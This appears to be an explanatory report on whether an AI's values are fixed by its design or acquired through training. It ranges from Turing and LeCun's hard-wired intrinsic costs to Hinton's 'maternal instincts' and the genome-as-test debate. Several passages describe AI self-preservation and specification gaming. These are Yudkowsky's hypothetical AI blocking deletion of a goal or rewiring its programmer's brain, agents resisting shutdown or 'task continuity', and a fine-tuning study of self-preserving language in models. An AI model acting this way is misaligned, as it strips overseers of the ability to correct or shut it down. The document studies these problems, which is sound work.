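# Can an AI's values be set by its architecture or initial state, or do they come from what it learns?

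## What a designer fixes and what a system learns

An AI system that chooses among actions favours some results over others, and researchers disagree about where these preferences, or values, come from. Some think a designer can set them before the system learns anything, by building a goal into its architecture or initial state. Others think the system gets its values from what it learns, whatever its initial design.

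Suppose we want a household robot not to hurt people. On the design view, an engineer wires a pressure sensor in the gripper to a fixed penalty, so the robot rates any plan that ends in a squeezed arm as bad. No later training can change the wiring. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a general design with hard-wired penalties of this kind. On the learning view, the robot starts with nothing built in about arms. It learns to be gentle because its trainers show it many examples of people handling each other with care and correct it when it is rough. The AI researcher Pei Wang argues for educating machines in roughly this way. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* applies the learning view to today's chatbots. On its account, they absorb values from the human writing they train on, and feedback on their answers then refines those values.

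The distinction is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine to imitate an adult human mind. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method. He observed that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience not usually called education. So he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

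The notebook is close to an empty vessel, but it does have some mechanism, and Turing had definite ideas about what it should do. He wanted the machine built so that whatever happened just before a punishment signal became less likely to happen again, and whatever happened just before a reward signal became more likely. He noted that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also described a built-in link between accepting an order and acting on it. Suppose the machine's store of well-established facts includes "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true". The machine infers the order itself, adds it to the store, and starts the homework because it is built to act on orders it has accepted. Its trust in the teacher, however, is only an entry in the store, and a different upbringing could have put a different entry there. Much of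 the later dispute about AI values concerns how much a designer can build in and how much has to go into the store.

### How a neural network comes to be

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the connection's weight, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

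Before training, the probabilities are worthless. Training consists of one step repeated a vast number of times. The training program feeds in a stretch of text and looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually came next. It then computes a loss, −ln *p*. If *p* was 0.1 the loss is about 2.3; had *p* been 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the program moves every weight a little way downhill:

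new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

Nobody programs the resulting patterns into the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image network, early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces.

The whole process fits in one line:

final weights = Train(architecture, initial weights, objective, data)

Most companies keep some of these inputs secret. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives all of them.

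| Input | What it is | In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | The fixed structure: the parts, how they connect, what can pass between them | A transformer with 32 layers |
| Initial weights, or initial state | The values of all adjustable numbers before the training under discussion begins | Random draws centred on 0, standard deviation 0.02 |
| Objective | The quantity that training raises or lowers | Loss on predicting the next token, plus a small stabilising term |
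| Data | The examples and feedback | About 3.9 trillion tokens in the first stage, over 95% of them from the web |

A transformer is a network with an "attention" mechanism, which lets it draw more on the parts of the input that matter most for each prediction. Training has its own settings, such as the learning rate, and the order of the data also affects the result. The OLMo 2 developers ran the last stretch of base training for this model three times, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the three sets of weights.

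Learned content is the concepts, skills and, on the learning view, preferences that the final weights hold because of data and feedback. Nothing in the table's first two rows refers to kindness, honesty or anything else in the world. The developers made their latest architectural changes because experiments showed that training ran more steadily with them. But a structure can favour an outcome without referring to it. Many sets of weights fit the same data equally well, and a learner's tendency to settle on some of them rather than others is its inductive bias.

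Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses general data and produces a base model. Post-training covers the later stages that shape behaviour, including further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the larger version of OLMo 2's successor took about 47 days to reach a finished base model and about 9 days for post-training. Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number given. He therefore expected rewards to be only part of the teaching. Ordinary text provides far more information, since each token identifies one correct answer from a vocabulary of roughly a hundred thousand.

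Writers on AI values often say "architecture" when they mean the objective. Cosmos Institute uses the word for an older picture of advanced AI, in which a specified objective is placed on top of a learned world model (the part of a system that represents its surroundings and predicts what will follow from an action). Even the OLMo 2 developers list the weight of their stabilising term, which is part of the loss, in a table of architectural changes. LeCun's cost is also an objective. It is architectural only in its placement, in a part of the system that training cannot change, and a goal computed by such a part is hard-wired. The difference matters when someone claims that "the architecture" produced a value, because changing the objective inside the same network is a different experiment from changing the network under the same objective.

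### Values, abilities and limits

In this report, values are stable tendencies to favour some outcomes over others across many situations. As with Turing's rewards, the word does not imply feelings. In *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo separates goals, which concern consequences (making money, world peace), from principles, which concern the action itself (whether it misleads someone, whether it breaks a promise). Both count as values here if an outcome can include facts about the action, such as that someone has told a lie. Kokotajlo also doubts that such tendencies hold everywhere, since an agent may pursue consistent goals in circumstances like those of its training but behave unpredictably, though still competently, in very strange ones. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about a system's values should include the range of situations in which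 people have tested the claim.

Values are easy to confuse with capabilities and affordances. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, separates both from propensities in its list of sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning over long periods. Propensities are its inclinations, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances come largely from the setting, including which tools the model can reach and how closely people oversee it. The chapter rightly classes the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. Its propensities are a wider class than values, though, because they include making up facts and performing unreliably, which a system can do without favouring any outcome.

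Suppose an AI system keeps making plans that use the internet, and an engineer unplugs the network cable. The system can no longer send anything, but it still wishes to, in the thin sense of "wish" that the definition allows, because the traffic resumes when the cable is plugged back in. Good conduct in a confined system is therefore poor evidence about its values. Better evidence comes from a system that has the ability and access to do something and, over many varied occasions, does not do it. Even then, the observer is inferring the system's values. Turing expected that a machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

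### Three strengths of the claim

"Design" here means the architecture, the initial weights and any objective fixed in advance. The claim that the design sets an AI's values can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- The design determines values. Two systems of the same design end up with the same values whatever data they train on, so long as the data suffice to make them competent.
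- The design makes some values likelier. Given the same data, systems of one design end up with a certain value more often than systems of another.
- The design only limits what values can do. It has no say in what the system favours, but it blocks some of the actions through which the system could get it.

The claim that a system's design determines its values requires V(Train(architecture, initial weights, objective, data)) to stay the same as the data vary, where V(*w*) stands for the values of a system with weights *w*. One well-measured pair of systems with the same design and different values would refute it. The claim about likelihood is statistical, so no single counterexample can refute it, and testing it takes many training runs with one input changed at a time. An engineer can establish the claim about limits without any facts about training, by showing that the blocked action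 stays blocked.

The robot's pressure sensor shows how easily the claims can be confused. The wiring certainly determines the penalty, but it may not determine whether the robot is gentle, because a robot that learned to move people aside with its elbow, where there is no sensor, would incur no penalty. A mechanical stop that keeps the gripper from closing too far would protect arms without making the robot any gentler.

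### Hard cases

A pretrained model about to undergo fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) seems to break the scheme, since its starting weights already hold a large part of what people have written. Is that initial state, or learned content? It is both, relative to different stretches of training:

base weights = Train(architecture, random weights, prediction loss, general data)

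final weights = Train(architecture, base weights, new objective, new data)

The model that pretraining produces is the initial state for post-training. The Olmo 3 developers trained one base model into three versions: one that writes out long reasoning before it answers, one that answers briefly without it, and one that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They released the last version partly so that researchers could study how the base model's data affect what reinforcement learning achieves. Someone who says that such a model's values were "there from the start" may only mean that they came from pretraining, which supports the learning view. The stages also overlap, because the developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's later data to prepare for post-training. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012)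 mentions a more extreme possibility, a digital mind copied in detail from a human brain, which might inherit that person's motivations. Its initial state would contain what that person had learned over a lifetime.

A reward function sets the objective a system is trained on, but it doesn't fully determine the values the system learns. Kokotajlo recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny network to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" had earned the same reward in every training maze, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. Kokotajlo attributes the result to inductive bias, and concedes that predicting such biases is closer to an art than a science.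 An objective can also contain learned content. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on people's judgements of the system's outputs, and developers often train a second network on those judgements to do the scoring.

The remaining case is an instruction that someone writes at run time. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions and background it receives before a user's conversation begins, and users of AI agents commonly state the agent's goal in ordinary language. Neither changes the model's weights, so neither is one of the four inputs to training. Kokotajlo groups system prompts with the written guidelines that companies use in training, as two kinds of written goal specification. The distinction matters here because a guideline used in training changes the weights, while a prompt is only input to a model that has already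 been trained. An agent told to book a flight has that goal temporarily. Its tendency to follow such instructions lasts longer and came from something earlier, as did the trust in the teacher in Turing's homework example. A company can make a product's behavior stable by placing the same prompt before every conversation, but the same model may behave quite differently under another prompt.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

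Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how a system gets its goals, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal is not necessarily easy in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This version does not favour the design view or the learning view either. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* accepts the thesis but finds it uninformative about the goals of the agents that people are likely to meet.

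Bostrom argues that if designers can engineer a goal system that stably pursues the goal they chose, then anyone who knows that goal can predict what the agent will pursue, and a more intelligent agent will have more resources for pursuing it. Proposals for hard-wired goals are attempts to engineer such a goal system.

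## Goals written into the architecture

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) made an early attempt to design such a goal system. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people rather than harm them. He thought AI might improve far past the human level, so he ruled out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also assumed that people could not restrain it by force. Its good conduct therefore had to come from its own goals.

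### Content and structure in "Creating Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. The content problem is to build an AI that makes a particular decision correctly, which for the household robot would include knowing that squeezing an arm is bad. The acquisition problem is to build an AI that can learn what friendliness requires, so that the robot could pick up such knowledge from the people around it. The structure problem is to build an AI that wants to learn this, and in the robot the structure would be whatever leads it to seek people's corrections.

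Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* largely separates the content of an AI's goals from the structure that holds them. He groups acquisition and structure as "architectural" problems and compares them to the wiring of the brain. A limited amount of genetic information wires up the hippocampus, which then stores a lifetime of memories. The Alignment Forum's wiki page on the book describes its subject as the architecture of goal systems and not their content. That is right about the emphasis, but Yudkowsky does assume some content, namely that the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration and should try to fulfil people's requests. He also thinks a learner that starts without strong ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

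He put structure first because he considered it nearly certain that programmers would make mistakes about content, and such mistakes are very hard to undo if the AI treats its goals as correct by definition. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, which are goals it doesn't pursue for the sake of any other goal, and its programmers want to delete the third. If the AI allows the change, its future self will work towards only two of its three current goals, so blocking the change is better by the standard of those goals. Subgoals don't cause this trouble because the AI can drop one that turns out not to serve its supergoals, just as someone who wants to open a door to get to work loses interest in it on learning that it leads to a cupboard.

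Yudkowsky's remedy was to make supergoals more like subgoals in this respect. The AI would treat its supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about what is friendly, and a programmer's correction would count as evidence. He warned that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough, because the AI may end up pursuing whatever signal adjusts the probabilities. In one of his invented dialogues, for example, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it sets out to turn the universe into copies of him. After a patch makes its highest goal his satisfaction with its goals, the AI proposes to rewire his brain so that he is perfectly satisfied.

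In Yudkowsky's ideal case, different teams would start with different mistakes and still arrive at the same Friendly AI. The AI's final values would then depend much more on its structure than on its exact starting content. He did not think this would happen automatically, since the AI needs some correct content to reach that result. The structure is also not hard-wired, because he had in mind an AI that can rewrite its own code and would keep the structure only as long as it saw reason to. His case rests on arguments and invented dialogues, which show how a goal system might fail but can't establish that his own design would work.

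### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yudkowsky wanted an AI's highest goals to stay open to correction, but LeCun wants its basic goals to be fixed. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes an agent made of the parts below. He has since called the approach objective-driven AI.

| Part | What it does | Can training change it? |
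| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings | Yes |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a series of actions | Yes |
| Intrinsic cost | Gives a present or predicted state a number for how bad it is | No |
| Critic | Predicts the intrinsic cost of later states | Yes |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the cheapest series | Yes |
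| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Its contents change as the agent runs |
| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for the task at hand | Yes |

The agent's aim is to keep its cost low over the long run. It begins by turning its sensor readings *x* into a description of the current state, s[0] = Enc(*x*). The actor proposes a series of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model predicts the states that would follow, one step at a time:

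s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module then rates each predicted state with a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is a fixed intrinsic cost and each TC is a trained term that belongs to the critic. The multipliers u and v set how much each term counts. Adding up the costs of all the predicted states gives the total for the plan:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

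The actor changes the actions to lower F, the world model predicts again, and the loop continues until the agent has found a series with a low F. The agent carries out only the first action or first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan.

LeCun requires every part to be differentiable, so the agent can calculate how much F would rise or fall if an action changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but planning keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the actions. Engineers have long used this planning method, called model-predictive control, with world models they wrote by hand. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, stress that the world model in this design is learned. They also contrast the design with reinforcement learning. An agent that can compute its own costs needn't act in the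 real world to find out how bad an action would be, so the household robot could work out that a collision is bad without having one.

LeCun locates the agent's basic drives in the intrinsic cost. For a robot, they would include equivalents of pain and hunger, such as a high cost for excessive force or a low battery. They could also include a drive to stand up and walk, curiosity, and social drives that make human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. The cost might also rise when the robot wields a dangerous tool. An earlier summary, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), adds a cost for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun calls fixed costs that restrain the agent in this way guardrails.

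He makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Neither learning nor outside modification may alter it. This also protects a mistaken cost function, and programmer mistakes were what worried Yudkowsky. If the designers of the household robot forget to penalise scalding, the robot can't add that penalty to its intrinsic cost later. The designers would have to replace the module, which puts them in the same position as Yudkowsky's programmers with the unwanted third goal. The outcome would depend on whether the robot could foresee the replacement and what cost it computed for a future in which that happened.

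LeCun argues for hard-wiring an agent's goals rather than its behaviour. A programmed routine may fail when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. An objective is also simpler to design than a complete set of behaviours. He lists two further methods that rely on learning. An agent can copy an expert's actions, or it can infer the expert's aim from observation and store that aim in the critic.

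### The robot and the cup

Suppose the robot has to fetch a cup. A fast path that passes close to a person has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 10, while a slow path has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the slow path because the total cost is 3, compared with 11 for the fast path. If its learned person-detector misses the person, the guardrail cost of the fast path becomes 0 and the total falls to 1, so the robot takes the fast path even though the guardrail is unchanged.

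Two other changes have the same effect.

| Situation | Fast path | Slow path | The robot takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything works | 1 + 10 = 11 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Slow path |
| The detector misses the person | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Fast path |
| The guardrail's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Fast path |
| A blocked door raises the slow path's task cost to 12 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 12 + 0 = 12 | Fast path |

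The missed person is the hardest of these problems to fix. The intrinsic cost takes its input from perception or the world model, which are both learned, so the meaning of that input depends on training even though the function itself is fixed. This is an instance of the general problem of locating a learned concept. LeCun also says that the slope of the cost can be used to train perception and the world model, as well as to plan. If designers let it adjust the person-detector, training would push the detector towards missing people, because the guardrail cost disappears whenever it misses one. They could avoid this by training perception and the world model only to predict what happens next, and LeCun does want prediction to be the main way the world model learns.

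Failing to detect the person seems to be a failure of ability rather than values, since repairing the detector brings back the slow path. The distinction is less clear for a guardrail against harm or disrespect. A system that has learned a poor notion of disrespect will behave disrespectfully consistently across many situations, which is hard to distinguish from having poor values.

In LeCun's design, the configurator sets the multipliers u and v so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the matters still to be defined. If the configurator set the guardrail's multiplier below 0.2, the robot would take the fast path. This problem is easier to solve, because designers could make the guardrails' multipliers constant too, though the agent would lose some flexibility.

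The blocked door shows that adding a guardrail term to the total cost discourages an action but doesn't forbid it. The robot will pass close to the person whenever the detour's cost is high enough. A designer who wants a prohibition has to add a rule that the agent rejects any plan whose guardrail cost exceeds some limit, however low its other costs are. With the door blocked, the robot would then take the slow path despite its cost of 12. The rule still doesn't protect a person the detector has missed.

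The agent can also act without the guardrail. Planning is slow, so LeCun gives the agent a second way of acting, in which a learned policy goes straight from the current state to an action without using the world model or the cost. The policy is trained to produce actions like those the agent chose through careful planning. A policy that has copied many careful plans should be careful in similar situations, but that carefulness is learned. The cost module still records how bad things are, for use in later training, but it doesn't check the action before the robot moves.

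### Learned values inside a hard-wired design

LeCun's design also leaves room for values that come from other people. Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic model the influence of culture, norms and other people. This sits a little awkwardly with the way the critic learns. In LeCun's simplest version, the memory supplies a past state together with the intrinsic cost at some later time, and training reduces the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction:

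loss = (IC(later state) − TC(earlier state))²

A critic trained only in this way learns about norms insofar as they help predict the intrinsic cost. If human praise lowers that cost, the robot could learn that a tidy kitchen tends to bring praise, and it would then favour plans that leave the kitchen tidy. In a household where people praised speed, a robot with the same fixed drive would learn to favour speed. If the robot inferred an expert's aims and stored them in the critic, the people around it would influence its preferences even more directly.

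So LeCun's own proposal supports the claim that a system's design can make some values more likely, but not the claim that it determines them. A robot whose design penalizes human pain has a reason to learn what causes pain that a robot without this penalty would lack. Researchers could measure how much more likely the design makes such values by building several agents with the same fixed guardrail, training their perception on different data, and counting violations in situations unlike the training ones. They would need to run the same agents without the guardrail for comparison.

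The 2022 paper sets out a vision and reports no such test. LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes his current work as building systems that find an abstract representation of a phenomenon and make predictions within it. This is the world-model part of the 2022 design. He still holds that an intelligent machine needs one component to search for solutions and another to check them, and that a person can specify a target state and let an optimisation procedure find the steps. He expects scientists to keep telling AI systems what to work on even if the systems are better researchers. He and Manyika do not discuss guardrails or how to test them.

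### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a mother and her baby are our only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He argued that a superintelligent system that cared for people as a mother does would not want to lose that care, because it would not want them to die. Hinton did not specify a mechanism and said it was unclear to him how to do this technically. The word "instinct" suggests something built in before learning, but the proposal does not rule out instilling the care through training.

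LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own view. LeCun wanted to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He named empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails and compared hard-wired objectives to the instincts and drives of animals.

The reply places the instinct in the intrinsic cost but doesn't specify how to create it. Empathy would need a term that rises when a person nearby is suffering. That term would depend on a learned detector of suffering, just as the cup-fetching robot's guardrail depends on a learned detector of people, and suffering is much harder to detect than a person. LeCun's phrase "subject to guardrails" also sounds like a prohibition, but his published cost is a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty.

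The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that computers lack the biology that care depends on. If care has to include feeling, his objection may well defeat Hinton's proposal. It has less force if the aim is only a stable tendency to protect people, because a cost function could in principle produce that tendency without hormones or a body. The objection still weakens the analogy with mothers. Mothers' fairly reliable care for their babies is no evidence that a penalty in a machine would be reliable, because the two mechanisms have little in common.

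### A design without self-preservation

LeCun and Hinton want to add a drive. A preprint from June 2026 proposes to leave one out. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that a superintelligence can be safe only if it places no value on its own survival, and calls this a necessary architectural condition. The definition compares two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the agent is running in one and not in the other:

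U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

U measures how much the agent values a state, and G measures how well that state achieves the agent's final goal. If continuing to run lets the agent achieve 5 more units of its goal, it values doing so at 5 units, with nothing extra for staying alive.

This still leaves the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot halfway to the cup will not deliver it if someone shuts it down, and Mao accepts that an indifferent agent may resist a shutdown that would set back its goal. The preprint therefore also bans the agent from using its own existence as a variable in planning. Mao concedes that a capable system might get around the ban by planning for "task continuity", and leaves this as an open problem.

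The property is also less architectural than the title suggests. Mao would produce it mainly through rewards, giving the system none for being present in future episodes and some for helping its successors. These are choices of objective, and what a network learns from them depends on training. Mao even suspects that current models learned their self-preserving behaviour from human writing.

The preprint's main experiment changed only the training data. Mao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on 500 synthetic passages written in a tone of accepting one's own end. A scoring program then compared 100 self-descriptions from before fine-tuning with 100 from after. The score for references to the model's own future fell from 0.728 to 0.567, and the score for attachment to goals fell from 0.952 to 0.711. As a control, Mao fine-tuned the same model on 500 passages in which an AI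 expresses a wish to persist. The score for future references rose slightly, to 0.746, but the score for attachment to goals fell to 0.818, when it should have risen. Mao attributes this drop to the scoring program, which responds to purposeful language in general. All three versions have the same architecture, so the result is evidence that data can change how a model talks about its future, but not that a design can remove a model's preference for persisting.

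Mao concedes that measuring outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that never had a preference for its own survival from one that has learned not to express such a preference, because both can produce the same outputs. Mao suggests looking for the preference in the network's internal representations, and giving the system real means of preventing its own shutdown to see whether it uses them. Mao leaves both tests for later work.

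## How a fixed goal can refer to a learned concept: the human genome as a test

Mao proposed looking for a preference inside a network that has already been trained. A designer who wants to fix a goal before training can't do this, because the concepts the goal refers to haven't formed yet. The household robot's guardrail had a version of this problem because it relied on a learned detector of people. In July 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner turned the problem into a general argument and applied it to the human genome. Genes shape a brain before it has learned anything, yet most people come to fear death and to care about others. If genes attach such feelings directly to learned concepts, AI designers might be able to copy the method.

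### Turner's argument

Suppose designers want an AI that values trees for their own sake. They plan to write a goal that looks up how many trees the AI's world model contains and rates a higher number as better. Turner's objection has three steps:

1. The goal has to draw on the AI's own concept of a tree, because that is where its information about trees is.
2. The concept forms during learning. Before training, nobody knows which circuits will hold it or how they will encode it.
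3. So nobody can write a program in advance that finds the concept and reads the number of trees from it.

Turner is willing to assume that the AI will learn roughly the same concept of a tree that people have. The only difficulty is that its designers can't connect a goal to that concept before it exists.

Turner reasons the same way about genes. A person's concept of death is a pattern of activity in neurons, and it probably doesn't form in the same place in every brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who makes a similar argument, points out that people differ in how they think about death and that young children may have no concept of it. Even if the concept formed within the same millimetre of everyone's temporal lobe, genes would still have to specify the individual neurons. Turner concludes that genes can't specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and then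 causes fear. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner or helping one's family.

He doesn't deny that genes influence all of these. They help to build the whole brain, much as developers shape a trained network by choosing its training method and data. He denies only that genes can wire a reaction directly to the thought. In his view, at least one of these statements must be true:

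- Fixed machinery can get at learned concepts after all, and the genome does it in a way that AI designers could use too.
- The genome does it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly address the great majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner argues for the last statement and infers that human values develop from fairly simple innate machinery, such as reward circuits and the settings of the brain's learning processes.

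The genome could specify a circuit that finds the concept of a person by its position if that concept always formed in the same place relative to others. This might happen if brains always learned to detect edges first, then shapes, then people. But Turner points out that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person. If that circuit were an important cause of caring about other people, those born blind would lack its effects.

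This is a good argument against a circuit that works by position, but evolution might have produced another kind. Turner at first put the chance of that at under 4%. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate to about 8% that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a dispute about why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but the psychologist Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. All of these percentages are Turner's personal judgement.

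### What a fixed circuit can read

Turner allows one large exception, because signals from the senses arrive at predictable places. Genes could wire a detector of cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the retina, and the detector could trigger a reward without using any learned concept. An AI designer can likewise attach a fixed detector to a camera or a pressure sensor. So a goal doesn't have to use a concept the system has learned if a rough substitute is good enough. But a fixed detector of green, branching shapes would count plastic trees as trees, and it wouldn't respond when the AI was only planning to plant a forest.

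Rough detectors can still get learning started. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, calls this proxy matching. One of his examples is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick comes to follow its parents. An innate circuit responds to large moving things that stay nearby, which in normal life are almost always the chick's parents. As the chick follows them, the learning part of its brain forms a much more detailed concept of them, which gradually takes over from the crude detector. After that, the chick will follow only its parents or a very good imitation. Its genes never contained a description of its parents or specified where in the brain the concept would form.

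Animals make mistakes that fit this account. During the early sensitive period, a chick can imprint on a human or a glider. Cannell thinks something similar happens in people, who rarely feel attracted to those they grew up with. This lack of attraction doesn't extend to relatives who grew up apart, which is what we would expect if the innate circuit responds to childhood familiarity rather than kinship.

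Turner replied that imprinting starts from things the chick can sense directly, so it isn't a case of genes locating a learned concept. Cannell answered that his mechanism is reliable only when the early environment is reasonably normal. I think these positions conflict less than the exchange suggests.

The chick becomes attached to what its learned concept represents, even though the innate circuit has no access to that concept. So Turner's third step could be true, and a fixed mechanism could still attach a value to a concept as the concept forms.

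The mechanism needs a proxy, which is hard to name for some values. When a critic suggested that rough proxies might cover power, status and scams, Turner replied that he couldn't think of one that would explain why people care so robustly about punishing cheats. He had considered a circuit that detects physiological anger but found it implausible.

### Older signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, thinks Turner overlooks the control circuits that animals had before they evolved a cortex, the outer part of the brain where much of human learning takes place. Animals found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before they had a cortex, so their bodies already contained circuits for these purposes. Kulveit argues that evolution connected the new learning machinery to these older circuits through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. "Not hungry" then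 becomes a goal state for the brain, and the animal uses what it learns about food to reach it.

Kulveit argues that because the brain learns partly to predict signals from the body, concepts that matter for survival become tied to those signals as the concepts form. In his example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old bodily fear response. Turner concedes that he should have discussed the older circuits, but he asks for evidence that they give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

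Part of this disagreement is about what counts as access. Kulveit describes a learned association with a fixed signal, whereas Turner was arguing against a direct connection that is there from the start. For AI, the practical question is which values have a suitable signal. Designers can build in a fixed penalty for a low reading on a robot's battery gauge, and the robot will learn which places and actions affect the reading, but they have no such gauge for honesty.

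### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes has worked out in more detail how innate signals and learned concepts might connect. He writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that learns and thinks on principles similar to the human brain's and can do everything people can do. *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), the third post in his introductory series, divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if it starts with random connections or an empty memory.

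The Learning Subsystem is more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains innate reactions and drives. In outline, they work together like this:

1. The learning part predicts incoming sensory signals and builds a world model out of its successes and failures. The model is a huge set of unlabelled entries, and nothing marks one of them as "wasp".
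2. The steering part has simpler sensory circuits of its own. When one of them detects something important, such as the pain of a sting, the steering part triggers an innate reaction and sends out a reward or penalty.
3. Trainable predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, connect the two. Each takes in whatever is active in the learning part and learns to predict one of the steering part's signals.
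4. Later, when the person considers a plan, the predictors respond to the thought of it. The steering part reacts to their predictions, and its reward or penalty makes the plan more or less attractive.

The steering part has roughly the role of the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design, and the predictors have the role of his trained critic. A simplified learning rule shows why nobody needs to know a concept's address in advance:

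prediction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + r × (actual signal − prediction) × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the activity of entry i, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and r is the learning rate. Suppose that only entry 5,172 is active when a child sees a wasp, with an activity of 1. All the connections start at 0, r is 0.5, and a sting produces a signal of 1. The first sting raises the entry's connection to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. Just thinking of a wasp now produces most of the alarm. In another child's brain the wasp might be entry 88,014, and the same rule would strengthen that entry's connection instead.

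So a fixed rule can train a connection that responds to the concept, even though nobody could have specified that connection in advance. But the connection will respond to whatever best predicts the signal. A child who has been stung by wasps a few times may also become afraid of hoverflies, which look like wasps but don't sting. An AI designer using this method would need a signal that coincided with the intended concept and not with a similar one.

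Social feelings are harder to explain because an insult causes no physical pain. Some pattern in the learning part of the brain represents the fact that someone is insulting me, and that pattern has to trigger the appropriate innate reaction. Byrnes calls this the "symbol grounding problem" in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he offers a possible solution that combines several mechanisms. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, applies simple visual rules of thumb. The amygdala uses supervised learning, and the brainstem draws attention to certain things and changes how fast other parts learn. Byrnes calls the result a sketch. It draws on research about real brain structures, but the way he fits them together is still a hypothesis.

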